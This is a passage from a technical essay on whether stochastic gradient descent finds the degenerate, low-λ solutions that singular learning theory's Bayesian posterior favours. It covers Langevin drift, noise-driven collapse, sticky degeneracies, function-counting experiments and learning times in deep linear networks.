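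dx = −(1/η) ∇V(x) dt + √2 dB

where V is the loss and dB is Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 10,000 steps.

One of Larsson's examples is the loss V = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂). With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, this is x₁⁴x₂², which is zero on both axes. Near the horizontal axis, where x₂ = 0, the loss rises like x₂², so λ = 1/2. Near the vertical axis, where x₁ = 0, it rises like x₁⁴, so λ = 1/4 and the parameters there are more degenerate.

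Suppose a run starts on the horizontal axis at x₁ = 1. The gradient is zero everywhere on the axis, but the noise keeps pushing x₂ away from zero, and the gradient keeps pushing it back. This motion across the axis is much faster than the motion along it. Whenever x₂ is not zero, the loss also slopes in the x₁ direction, with slope 4V/x₁, so each gradient step moves x₁ toward zero.

To find the average size of this push, we need the average of V/η over the fast motion. It is 1/2 at every value of x₁, because x₂ makes smaller excursions where the valley is steeper. The average push is therefore −(4/x₁) · (1/2) = −2/x₁, and the motion along the axis is approximately

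dx₁ = −(2/x₁) dt + √2 dB

The push grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero. On average, x₁² falls by 2 per unit of time, so a run from x₁ = 1 reaches the vertical axis in half a unit on average, or about 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. After that, the run moves up and down the vertical axis and does not return to the horizontal one. A push of −1/(2x₂) also acts toward the centre along the vertical axis, but it is too weak to keep the run near the centre.

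The drift moves the run toward lower local free energy. Integrating exp(−V/η) over x₂ at a fixed x₁ gives the volume of good parameters around that point of the axis, which is proportional to 1/x₁². The slope of the logarithm of this volume is −2/x₁, the same as the drift, although the algorithm never computes a volume. The strength of the drift, 2, is the ratio of the two λ values.

For the commenters' cross, k₁ and k₂ are both 1, so the push is −1/x₁. The run reaches the centre and stays there. Langevin dynamics therefore has the kind of mechanism the sceptical reader asked for, one that draws it toward degenerate solutions.

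### What Larsson proves in general

Larsson's theorem covers any non-negative analytic loss. Larsson groups zero-loss parameters with the same λ and multiplicity m into strata. A stratum is deeper if it has a smaller λ, or the same λ and a larger m. For each stratum, Larsson derives a random motion that stays in the stratum until it reaches a deeper one or leaves the region under study. This suggests that a run moves through deeper and deeper strata and ends in the deepest one it can reach without leaving the zero-loss set.

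The last step is unproven. Larsson proves that an energy function, which determines how a random process moves, converges to a limit on each stratum as the learning rate goes to zero. It is not known whether the runs themselves converge to the corresponding motion, or whether the motions on different strata combine into a single process. Larsson gives only a heuristic argument that a run cannot leave a deeper stratum once it arrives.

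The result allows for weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Weight decay adds a pull toward smaller weights within each stratum, much as a Gaussian prior favours smaller weights in the posterior.

The theorem describes motion among connected parameters with equal loss, so it doesn't explain the transitions in the autoencoder or the early stages of the transformers, where the loss fell and λ rose. It is more relevant to cases where λ fell while the loss or behaviour changed little, such as the late stages of Hoogland and colleagues' regression model and the last phase of the mouse experiment. A drift toward more degenerate parameters might explain those falls in λ, which the simple trade-off could not, but nobody has shown that it caused them.

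Larsson's λ also differs from Watanabe's because it describes the loss on a fixed training set instead of the population loss. Suppose a network with a single output has more parameters than training examples and fits every example exactly. Around a typical perfect fit, each example adds one direction in which the loss curves, so n examples give λ = n/2, whereas the λ of the population loss doesn't depend on n. Larsson calls connecting the two an interesting open problem.

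The theorem excludes ReLU networks, but the assumption of equal noise in every direction is probably the bigger obstacle to applying it to SGD.

### Drift under the noise of real SGD

The noise in SGD comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, so it varies with the parameters. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes this noise as extremely uneven, with more of it in directions where the loss curves steeply. It concludes that training is generally not well described as a system reaching equilibrium at a uniform temperature.

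*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that a model with parameter-dependent noise describes SGD more accurately than the Langevin model does. Without label noise, the distribution at the end of training shrinks to the single point that noiseless gradient descent reaches. We would expect this if the network can fit every example exactly, because the gradient of every batch is then zero and SGD stops moving.

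In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) worked out the drift for many kinds of noise. They assume that the best parameters form a smooth surface and that the loss curves upward in the same number of directions at every point on it. As in Larsson's example, fast noise across the surface causes a slow drift along it, over about 1/η² steps. If the noise is equal in every direction, the parameters drift toward a smaller product of the non-zero curvatures. If the noise comes from adding a fresh random error to the label at each step (label noise), they drift toward a smaller sum of the curvatures.

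This drift is toward flatter parameters, but not toward lower λ. On such a surface, λ is half the number of curved directions, which is constant by assumption. The curvatures affect only the constant term of the free energy. Larsson's result is new because it covers places where the surface crosses itself or the number of curved directions changes, and λ can fall only at such places.

Li and colleagues' formula applies to the horizontal axis of Larsson's example until the run reaches the centre. The table compares runs that start at x₁ = 1 under three kinds of noise, where c is the strength of the label noise.

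| Noise | Average push at x₁ | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in every direction | −2/x₁ | Reaches x₁ = 0 after 0.5 units of time on average |
| Label noise | −2c·x₁³ | Gets to x₁ = 0.1 after about 25/c units and never reaches 0 |
| Batch noise with a perfect fit and no label noise | 0 | Stays at x₁ = 1 |

When noise is equal in every direction, x₂ fluctuates more as the valley flattens, so the push toward the more degenerate axis gets stronger. Label noise in the x₂ direction weakens as the valley flattens, so the fluctuations stay the same size. The slope across them becomes gentler, and the push weakens. The run still moves toward the more degenerate axis, but it keeps slowing down and never reaches it.

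Even a slow drift can change what a model learns. Li and colleagues studied a linear regression with d inputs, of which only κ matter, and wrote each coefficient as u² − v². Ordinary gradient descent from a very large initialisation has an expected error of at least (1 − n/d) times the squared length of the true coefficient vector, where n is the number of examples. With half as many examples as inputs, the expected error is at least half that squared length. SGD with label noise recovers the true coefficients with high probability from a number of examples proportional to κ log d.

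At the end of such a run, only κ of the 2d parameters are non-zero, and the number of curved directions has fallen from n to at most κ. In this model, the drift toward flatness therefore leads to a more degenerate solution that also makes different predictions on new inputs.

### Balance points and collapsed units

Symmetries give batch noise another way to move parameters without changing the loss. For example, the loss stays the same if we multiply the weight a into a linear or ReLU unit by a positive constant and divide the weight b out of it by the same constant. Noiseless gradient descent with tiny steps keeps a² − b² constant, so weights that start unequal in size stay unequal.

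*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient noise removes this dependence on the starting point. In the simplest linear case, the noise in a is proportional to b and the noise in b is proportional to a. The smaller weight receives more noise, so its square grows faster on average, and a² − b² decays exponentially toward zero. The paper proves that, for a broad class of such symmetries, each set of equivalent parameters has exactly one balance point and SGD moves toward it. In a matrix factorisation experiment, SGD ended close to the predicted balance, while gradient descent from the same starting point ended an order of magnitude away.

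For the commenters' model θ₁θ₂x, this answers the objection without relying on Langevin noise. SGD drives θ₁² and θ₂² toward equality. On the cross at least one of them is zero, so they are equal only at the centre. This effect requires some label noise, because otherwise the gradient noise vanishes on the cross. Ziyin and colleagues argue that the gradient noise won't vanish for large language models, because they train on far more text than they could fit exactly.

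Balance usually has little to do with λ. If the model has to learn a non-zero slope, the solutions θ₁θ₂ = constant all compute the same function and have the same λ, and the noise only selects one of them. Murfet calls this kind of symmetry boring. The balance point needn't be flat either. Ziyin and colleagues found that SGD in a two-layer linear network moved to flatter solutions for some data distributions and to sharper ones for others.

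Noise can also simplify a network even if that means a higher training loss. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies sets of parameter values that SGD can never leave. For example, if a hidden unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, the gradient for those parameters is zero on every batch, so they stay at zero. If two units in the same layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. In both cases, the network works as if it had one fewer unit.

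Noise can pull a run into these settings because the noise shrinks as the run gets closer to them. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one step of each kind leaves the weight at 0.75 of its original size. Over many steps, the weight almost always shrinks toward zero.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues illustrate this with the loss (θ² − μ)²/4, which has minima at θ = ±√μ and a local maximum at θ = 0. With noise of strength ζθ, a run settles around one of the minima if ζ is small, but collapses to the local maximum if ζ² is more than 2μ. They also found that some units in trained deep networks had vanished or become duplicates.

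The collapse makes networks simpler, but for a different reason than free energy does. With enough data, a posterior would never concentrate at a local maximum of the loss. The pull also depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which doesn't appear in the free energy. This dependence might help explain why Lau and colleagues found lower λ in image classifiers trained with higher learning rates and smaller batches.

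### Degenerate points where SGD gets stuck

The same weakening of the noise can stop SGD before it reaches the most degenerate solution. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024) tested this on models of the form Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two parameters. The labels were pure noise, so the best solution was Q = 0 and the excess loss was proportional to Q². The batch size was 20 and the learning rate was 0.01 in the runs for which the post reports these settings. The λ values below follow Watanabe's definition.

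| Loss | λ | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|
| (w + 1.8)²(w − 1.8)⁴ | 1/2 at −1.8, 1/4 at 1.8 | Almost all of 10,000 runs were near 1.8 after 500 steps |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | 1/4 at −w₀, 1/6 at w₀ | Runs that started near −w₀ stayed there |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/3 at its centre | 1,000 runs crept toward the centre but had not reached it after 5,000 steps |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the line and at its centre | 1,000 runs stayed spread out along the line for 5,000 steps |

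In these models, the noise near a minimum is proportional to the curvature, so there is little or none in degenerate directions. In the first landscape, the ordinary minimum at −1.8 is steep and noisy. An unusual batch can push a run over the barrier to the other minimum, where the noise is lower and the run stays. Runs escaped only when the learning rate was above about 0.007 and the ordinary minimum was steep enough. Batch size mattered much less. In the second landscape, both minima are degenerate and have low noise, and no run crossed between them.

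The two-dimensional landscapes have no barrier. In the third, the loss still curves upward across the line, so batches keep pushing w₁ off it, and the slope there leads toward the centre. Away from the centre, this loss has the same form as Larsson's x₁⁴x₂². Label noise produces the slow, fading drift that Li and colleagues describe. By their formula, a run without momentum that starts one unit from the centre would cover less than a tenth of the distance to it in 5,000 steps, consistent with the slow progress in the experiment.

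In the fourth landscape, the gradient of Q is zero everywhere on the line, so every batch has zero gradient there and the runs don't move. The post treats this as a failure to find the more degenerate point. But the centre has the same λ as the rest of the line and differs only in its higher multiplicity, so the posterior concentrates only weakly around it. At 5,000 data points, the posterior's peak at the centre would still extend about 0.35 to either side.

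The result doesn't depend on that tie. If the loss were (w₁² + w₂²)⁴w₁⁴, λ would be 1/4 on the line and 1/6 at the centre, but the gradient of Q would still be zero on the line, so SGD would stay where it was. Larsson's analysis suggests that Langevin noise would carry a run to the centre. The pentagon's missing feature in the autoencoder was stuck for the same reason.

The post also compared the end points with a low-temperature posterior, which concentrates on the best parameters. In the first and third landscapes, the runs moved toward the same place as the posterior, but the two distributions had different shapes. In the second and fourth, the posterior concentrated at the most degenerate point as n grew, but the runs did not. The post conjectures that in the third landscape both distributions would end up entirely at the centre after infinite time. For neural networks in general, *Almost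 Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the long-run behaviour of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, which the degeneracies of the loss strongly affect.

These models have one or two parameters, while real networks have many directions that are neither completely flat nor completely free of noise. Still, the experiments show that the type of noise can determine the outcome. SGD tends to leave regions where the gradient noise is high and stay where it is low, as it is at degenerate points. But once SGD reaches a low-noise region, there may be nothing that draws it toward a more degenerate one nearby.

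### Regions that only look degenerate

All these results describe runs that have reached a minimum or come very close to one, but training of large networks often ends well before that. One can argue that degeneracy still matters because gradient noise hides small differences in loss. If two parameter settings differ in loss by too little to show through the noise, whose size depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, the optimiser favours neither. A region can therefore behave as if it were degenerate even if the loss has a single minimum there.

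The earlier example of a cross with a tiny bowl added, 0.000001 · (a² + b²), shows how this could work. In Larsson's equation with a learning rate of 0.01, the loss is multiplied by 100, so one unit from the centre the bowl adds only 0.0001. The noise has a much larger effect, so a run would move almost as if the bowl were absent. This is a possible reply to Vaintrob's point that small imperfections destroy exact degeneracy.

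However, the reply treats the noise as a uniform temperature. Batch noise is weakest in flat directions, so SGD may fail to explore a region even when the differences in loss there are too small to detect. The apparent λ would also depend on the learning rate and batch size, so the ranking of solutions could differ between training runs that use the same network and data. Larsson also asks whether some extended notion of degeneracy could describe how SGD moves among parameters that are only nearly optimal, but leaves the question open.

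## Does SGD find solutions as often as the posterior says it should?

One way to compare SGD with Bayesian inference is to train the same network many times from random starting points, count how often training ends at each solution, and compare these frequencies with the posterior probabilities. The two agree closely in some experiments and differ widely in others. The agreement is closest for the labels that wide networks give to test inputs, but this provides little information about λ.

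A solution's posterior probability is harder to measure than how often SGD finds it. Drawing random parameters and keeping those that fit the data is infeasible for networks of useful size, so every experiment on them relies on an approximation. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* estimates the chance of drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about one in 10 to the power 360 million.

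### SGD near one minimum

Early work compared SGD's distribution over parameters with the posterior around a single minimum. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) extended their *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016). It assumed that the loss near the minimum is quadratic and that the gradient noise is Gaussian, with the same distribution everywhere in that region. Under these assumptions, SGD with a constant learning rate keeps moving, and its parameters end up with a Gaussian distribution around the minimum.

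The one-parameter case shows how this differs from the posterior. Let h be the curvature, v the variance of the gradient across data points, η the learning rate and B the batch size. For small ηh, the two variances are

SGD: ηv/(2hB)  Posterior: 1/(nh)

If the model can represent the true distribution, v equals h at the minimum, and SGD's variance becomes η/(2B) whatever the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 5, SGD's standard deviation is 0.01 in every direction. With 10,000 data points, the posterior's standard deviation is also 0.01 where the curvature is 1, but 0.001 where the curvature is 100, so SGD's standard deviation is ten times too large in the steeper direction.

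Mandt and colleagues choose the learning rate and a matrix that rescales the steps in different directions to bring SGD's distribution as close as possible to the posterior. This can make SGD a useful approximate sampler. But the analysis applies only to minima where the loss curves in every direction, which excludes degenerate minima, and it doesn't give the probability that a run reaches one minimum instead of another.

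*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* uses the name "strong volume hypothesis" for the claim that training draws samples from the posterior, and judges it likely to be false for real networks. The paper considers a weaker version more realistic, in which the share of runs that end in each basin is proportional to the basin's low-loss volume under the prior, even if SGD's distribution within the basin doesn't match the posterior.

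### Counting functions

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues counted functions instead of parameter regions. They treated two networks as the same solution if the networks agreed on the label of every input in a small test set. With 100 test inputs and two classes, there are about 10³⁰ possible functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had earlier found promising agreement and some possible signs of divergence.

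| Dataset | Task | Network | Training examples | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Odd or even handwritten digit | Fully connected | 10,000 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two groups of clothing | Fully connected, convolutional | 10,000 | 100 |
| IMDb | Positive or negative film review | LSTM, which reads text in order | 45,000 | 50 |
| Ionosphere | Two classes of ionosphere measurement | Fully connected | 301 | 50 |

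For SGD, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment. They usually stopped each run as soon as a full pass through the data left no training errors.

The Bayesian prior was the distribution from which the network's initial weights are drawn. A function's posterior probability is then, in principle, the share of parameters with no training error that compute it. Mingard and colleagues approximated this with a Gaussian process. As the hidden layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution that can be calculated from the architecture. For squared error, they drew outputs from the exact posterior of this process, converted them to labels and counted the functions. Cross-entropy has no exact formula, so they used a second approximation, expectation propagation, which made those comparisons less accurate.

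The MNIST experiment used squared error and compared a million SGD runs with a million Bayesian draws. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each sample, and SGD's frequency for these functions was usually within a factor of ten of the Bayesian frequency. Average test error was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for the Bayesian draws. The two sets of frequencies also correlated well for other datasets, architectures and variants of SGD.

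An error of a factor of ten, or 2.3 in free energy, is small when there are 10³⁰ candidate functions. But it can turn odds of 10 to 1 into even odds, so the posterior was more reliable at identifying the few functions that SGD often finds than at ranking them.

The agreement was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the MNIST training labels. The functions found by both training and Bayesian sampling then accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Test error was 13.4% after training and 5.8% for the Bayesian draws. Noisy labels spread the posterior over many more functions, and Mingard and colleagues suggest that other influences on training matter more when functions differ less in posterior probability.

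The optimiser's settings also affected the results. With cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimiser, average test error rose from 1.1% with batches of 32 to 2.7% with batches of 512. Raising the learning rate fourfold with the larger batches lowered the error to 2.1%. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size or learning rate, so it can't predict these changes. Mingard and colleagues call them second-order effects, and the correlation with the Bayesian probabilities remained strong across the settings they tried.

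They explain the correlation by comparing two volumes. A function's posterior probability measures the volume of parameters that compute it, and the frequency with which SGD finds it measures the volume of starting points from which training reaches it. If the first volume varies by many orders of magnitude between functions, the second probably varies with it. This argument is heuristic, but it doesn't require SGD to reach a steady state, so it can apply to runs that stop as soon as they fit the data.

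The experiment doesn't test Watanabe's formula. Mingard and colleagues didn't estimate λ, and their Bayesian calculations describe infinitely wide networks, while λ depends on the parameters of a finite one. Their results support using a posterior to predict which solutions SGD finds, but they aren't evidence for using λ log n to calculate that posterior.

### Counting finite networks directly

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) avoided the infinite-width approximation by using networks in which every weight is +1 or −1. The networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights and classified MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images into ten classes.

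Pakman and colleagues estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which flips a few weights at a time and penalizes combinations it has already visited often, making it less likely to return to them. Once it visits every combination about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how common each combination is among weight settings. The largest runs took more than three weeks.

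They then compared the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors to the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent on either the full dataset or batches. The table averages their results over three architectures and both datasets.

| Training examples | Random error-free network | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.1% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| 300 | 65.2% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
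| 600 | 71.0% | 81.7% | 79.5% |

The number of networks falls steeply on either side of the most common accuracy, so a random error-free network would rarely do as well as a trained one. In this experiment, gradient descent doesn't find solutions in proportion to their volume. Full-batch training did at least as well on average as SGD, so batch noise can't be the main reason.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's advantage generally shrinks as the dataset grows. They use this to reconcile two earlier results. In one, networks found by random guessing with at most 32 examples did worse than those found by SGD. In the other, which used larger datasets, typical low-loss networks often did as well as SGD's or better. In Pakman and colleagues' own data, most of the shrinkage occurred between 30 and 300 examples. From 300 to 600, SGD's advantage grew slightly in three of the six combinations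 of architecture and dataset.

Mingard and colleagues also found closer agreement as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 examples. But the comparison by accuracy is less strict than theirs, because two networks with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different images.

### SGD as diffusion through a porous material

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tried to derive SGD's distribution from singular learning theory itself. They start from the observation that weights move unusually slowly late in training. In ordinary Brownian motion, the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of time. They instead use

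R(t) ~ t^(1/d_walk)

where R is the distance and d_walk is greater than 2. Diffusion through a porous material behaves this way because dead ends and narrow channels slow the particles down. In the analogy, the pores are low-loss parameters, and λ describes their volume.

A second quantity, the spectral dimension d_s, measures how fast SGD spreads through this volume. The volume it has reached after time t grows as t to the power d_s/2. Hennick and De Baerdemacker combine the two using a relation from the physics of porous materials:

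d_walk = 2λ/d_s

An effective diffusion coefficient is a squared distance divided by the time needed to cover it. At a chosen length scale ξ, the time is proportional to ξ^(d_walk), which gives

D_ξ = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

For a small language model trained on children's stories, the estimated values are λ = 32 and d_s = 21.4, so d_walk is about 3. This means the model's weights would take about eight times as long to move twice as far, compared with four times as long in Brownian motion.

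The power law fits most of their networks well, but the fit is little evidence about λ. They calculate d_s by measuring the exponent with which distance grows over time and multiplying it by 2λ, so doubling the estimate of λ would double d_s and leave the predicted curve unchanged. They also report a strong correlation between λ and the total distance travelled in MNIST networks trained with large batches and low learning rates. This correlation doesn't rely on the diffusion model.

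If d_s is fixed, a smaller λ means faster diffusion when ξ is above 1, as the paper's discussion describes, but slower diffusion when ξ is below 1. The main experiment uses ξ = 0.5.

### The tempered posterior

Hennick and De Baerdemacker next look for a steady state, a distribution over parameters that further training leaves unchanged. In a region where D_ξ is roughly constant, they find

p(w) ∝ exp(−γLₙ(w)/D_ξ)

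where γ sets the strength of the gradient. With a flat prior, the ordinary posterior is proportional to exp(−nLₙ(w)). SGD's steady state is therefore a tempered posterior with β = γ/(nD_ξ). They interpret the tempering as a correction for how easily SGD can reach different parameters.

If two phases had the same β, tempering would only change the effective sample size from n to βn. The leading terms of the free energy would become βnL + λ log(βn), so the phases would rank at n data points as they do under the ordinary posterior at βn. In the earlier invented example, where the two phases swap at n = 647, a β of 1/2 would delay the swap to n = 1,294.

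But phases with different λ generally have different D_ξ, and the derivation covers only a region where λ is roughly constant. It describes how SGD spreads within a phase but doesn't determine how many runs end in each phase.

The derivation also replaces SGD's noise, which varies by direction, with a single number. The proof makes the resulting error small by taking the learning rate towards zero or the batch size towards infinity. That shrinks the noise in every direction but doesn't change the ratio of the noise in steep directions to the noise in flat ones. This ratio matters because, in the earlier polynomial examples, SGD stalled where the noise vanished, while Larsson's equal noise in every direction would have kept it moving.

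The steady state may not exist either. The conference abstract by Hennick and De Baerdemacker limits the result to plain SGD and a local steady state "if it exists". *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* notes that uneven noise and degeneracy can keep the weights circulating around critical points. It derives an approximately Boltzmann distribution for deep linear networks only when the labels are noisy. This distribution has the same general form as a tempered posterior.

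Reducing the noise doesn't necessarily bring SGD closer to the posterior. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a Bayesian study of how transformers learn to copy, points out that the result depends on the order of two limits. If we let training run forever at each fixed noise level, and then take the noise level toward zero, we get the low-noise posterior. If we remove the noise first, a run can stay permanently in whichever region it reaches.

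### The two-moons experiment

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the tempered posterior on the two-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points that a network must tell apart. They used 512 points and a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained the network from 500 random initializations, each for 200 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, and discarded runs that didn't converge.

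They sorted the solutions into clusters and compared how much probability SGD and the posterior gave to each. SGD overrepresented one cluster, whose solutions tended to have low λ. After they applied the tempering correction with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions almost matched. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions, was 0.009.

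The small number is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose ξ to bring the predicted SGD distribution as close as possible to the observed one. Tempering raises probabilities to a power and rescales them, and an adjustable power can remove a large mismatch. For example, if SGD put 90% of runs in one cluster and 10% in another, taking square roots would change the split to 75% and 25%. With only two clusters, the right power could make the split match any posterior that favoured the same cluster. Choosing ξ on one dataset and using it to predict the frequencies on another would be a stronger test.

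The Bayesian probabilities were also approximate. Hennick and De Baerdemacker sampled the posterior by Langevin dynamics, starting from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ. Each chain took about 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.00001. If the chains stayed near their starting points, the cluster probabilities partly reflect the choice of those points, and the chains would probably miss any region that SGD never reaches.

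The theory describes long-run behaviour, but each training run lasted only 800 steps (200 passes over 512 points in batches of 128). The experiment shows that one adjustable correction can reconcile two sets of cluster frequencies, but it doesn't establish that SGD had reached a steady state.

### A free energy for functions

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, describe the steady state in terms of functions instead of weights. Let e be the difference between the network's function and the target. For squared error, training with tiny noiseless steps changes it according to

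de/dt = −Me

where the operator M describes how quickly each kind of error shrinks. They then add noise of equal strength in every direction of function space. This can arise when the labels are very noisy and every batch is fresh. Around the current error r, their local free energy is

½⟨r, M⁻¹r⟩ − σ² log Ω + (σ²/2) log det(M⁻¹ + B)

The first term penalizes the remaining error, with a larger penalty for errors that training corrects slowly. Ω, the multiplicity, is the volume of parameter settings that compute the function, weighted by how often training reaches them. B measures how quickly log Ω falls as the function changes, and σ² is the noise level.

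Like Watanabe's free energy, this free energy combines fit with volume, but it has no λ log n term, so it doesn't predict a critical sample size. Its volume terms are proportional to the training noise. Unlike Watanabe's volume, Ω also depends on the optimiser and its settings. The ranking of two functions could change during a run on a fixed dataset, because the terms depend on the network's current state. Zhang and colleagues suggest this could explain grokking but don't calculate such a change in ranking.

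The formula can't yet predict how often SGD finds a given function. Zhang and colleagues define Ω as the part of the steady-state distribution that the error term doesn't explain, so calculating Ω exactly requires already knowing that distribution. They derive general properties of B for ReLU networks, which suggest that the networks learn smooth changes to the function faster. They acknowledge that ordinary batch noise varies with direction, and that a run follows the local distribution only if small fluctuations settle faster than M and r change.

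### Functions, weight regions and single runs

SGD and the posterior can agree on how often each function appears while favouring different regions of weight space. In the earlier polynomial model with loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², every point on the line w₁ = 0 gives the zero function, but λ is 1/3 at the centre of the line and 1/2 elsewhere on it. A count of functions would show perfect agreement whether SGD ended at the centre, where the posterior concentrates, or far from it on the line, so the count can't show whether SGD favours low λ.

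SGD can likewise match the posterior near one solution without matching it overall. In the toy autoencoder, the posterior at 1,000 data points strongly favours the hexagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move there from a pentagon. A sampler that started at the pentagons and stayed nearby could match SGD's distribution around them and miss the hexagon. The training runs also don't measure how often SGD finds each solution overall, because Chen and colleagues chose the starting points.

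Frequencies are also averages over starting points. Suppose half the starting points always lead to solution A and the other half always lead to B. If the posterior also gives each solution a probability of one half, the frequencies match exactly, although no run samples from the posterior. Changing the distribution of starting points could change the frequencies to 90% and 10%. Mingard and colleagues accounted for this by using the initial distribution of weights as their prior. λ would stay the same, because it is the same for all ordinary smooth priors.

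## Can one training run reach the solution the posterior prefers, and in time?

A training run can sometimes reach the solution the posterior prefers, but free energy doesn't predict how long that will take, because further passes through a fixed dataset don't change the posterior. Whether the run gets there at all depends on the shape of the loss between its current position and the preferred solution, which can't be read from the free energies of those two end points.

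Deep linear networks are good for comparing sample size with training time because the path training takes can be solved mathematically. They are also closely related to the toy autoencoder. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* points out that removing the ReLU from that model reduces it to finding principal components, a problem whose loss has one global minimum and a hierarchy of saddle points above it.

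### How long a linear network takes to learn

A deep linear network multiplies its input x by several matrices, one after another. Suppose the correct output is Mx for some fixed matrix M, and the inputs are whitened, meaning their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. M splits into modes, each of which sends one input direction to one output direction and multiplies it by a strength s, called a singular value. Levine recounts a result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli that the network learns each mode independently if the initial weights line up with these directions.

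In a two-layer network, the learned strength of a mode is a product a = uv, with one weight from each layer, and the mode's loss is ½(s − uv)². Gradient descent changes u at a rate proportional to v(s − uv), and v at a rate proportional to u(s − uv). If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and a follows

τȧ = 2a(s − a)

where ȧ is the rate of change of a and τ sets the unit of time. Growth is slow at first because the gradient for each weight contains the other weight, and both are small. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

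a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) · exp(−2st/τ))

Here a₀ is the starting value. The network has learned half the mode when a = s/2, which happens at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

| Starting value a₀ | Half-learning time for s = 1 | Half-learning time for s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.45τ | 6.21τ |
| 0.000001 | 6.91τ | 13.12τ |

A mode takes about 2.2τ/s to rise from 10% to 90% of s, whatever its starting value. With a₀ = 0.001, the weaker mode begins to rise just before the stronger one finishes. With a₀ = 0.000001, the loss is nearly flat for about 3τ between the two rises. During that time the network is close to a saddle, a point where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

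Depth changes the waiting time much more than the starting value does here. In a three-layer network with equal weights, the growth rate becomes 3a^(4/3)(s − a). For s = 1, the half-learning time is then 9.1τ from a₀ = 0.001 and 99τ from a₀ = 0.000001. The starting saddle is strict with two layers, meaning that the loss curves downward in some direction, but with three layers all the curvatures there are zero, so it is non-strict. According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), gradient methods almost always avoid strict saddles but can slow down so much near non-strict ones that training stops too early.

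These formulas describe training without noise. In a six-layer network with five modes, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* found that SGD learned the modes in the same order as full gradient descent, strongest first, but took longer. Noise along each mode peaked while the network was learning that mode and, without label noise, then fell to zero. A continuous-time simulation with a realistic model of this noise still got the timing wrong. In one comparison, it learned all the modes in about 30 units of time, while SGD took about 200.

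*Stochastic learning flow* (2026) studied the smallest network with this behaviour, which has two units per layer and two modes of different strength. The network passes two saddles before reaching a minimum, and the extra loss term that represents the effect of the noise peaks briefly as it passes each one.

Some nonlinear networks also learn in such stages. Levine cites a proof by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz for two-layer networks whose target depends on only a few inputs. The wait before each stage depends on how many new inputs the network has to combine at once.

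### Sample sizes for the same two modes

The following calculation is only an illustration. It compares the Bayesian free energies of solutions that use no modes, one mode or two, and treats them as separate, nested models, where model k allows every 5 × 5 matrix of rank at most k. It assumes the labels have Gaussian noise of variance 1 and sets the constants in the free energy to zero.

A 5 × 5 matrix of rank k has k(10 − k) free parameters, and λ is half that number. The three models have ranks 0, 1 and 2, so their values of λ are 0, 4.5 and 8. Lakkapragada tested the general version of this formula on 100 × 100 matrices at 20 different ranks. The estimates of λ varied quadratically with rank, as expected, but the coefficients were 13% to 14% below the theoretical ones.

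Adding a mode of strength s lowers the average loss by s²/2. Substituting this into the crossing equation gives the sample sizes below, beside the training times for a₀ = 0.001.

| Mode added | Fall in loss | Rise in λ | Equal free energy at n of about | Half-learning time | Data points per τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 31 | 3.45τ | 9 |
| s = 0.5 | 0.125 | 3.5 | 138 | 6.21τ | 22 |

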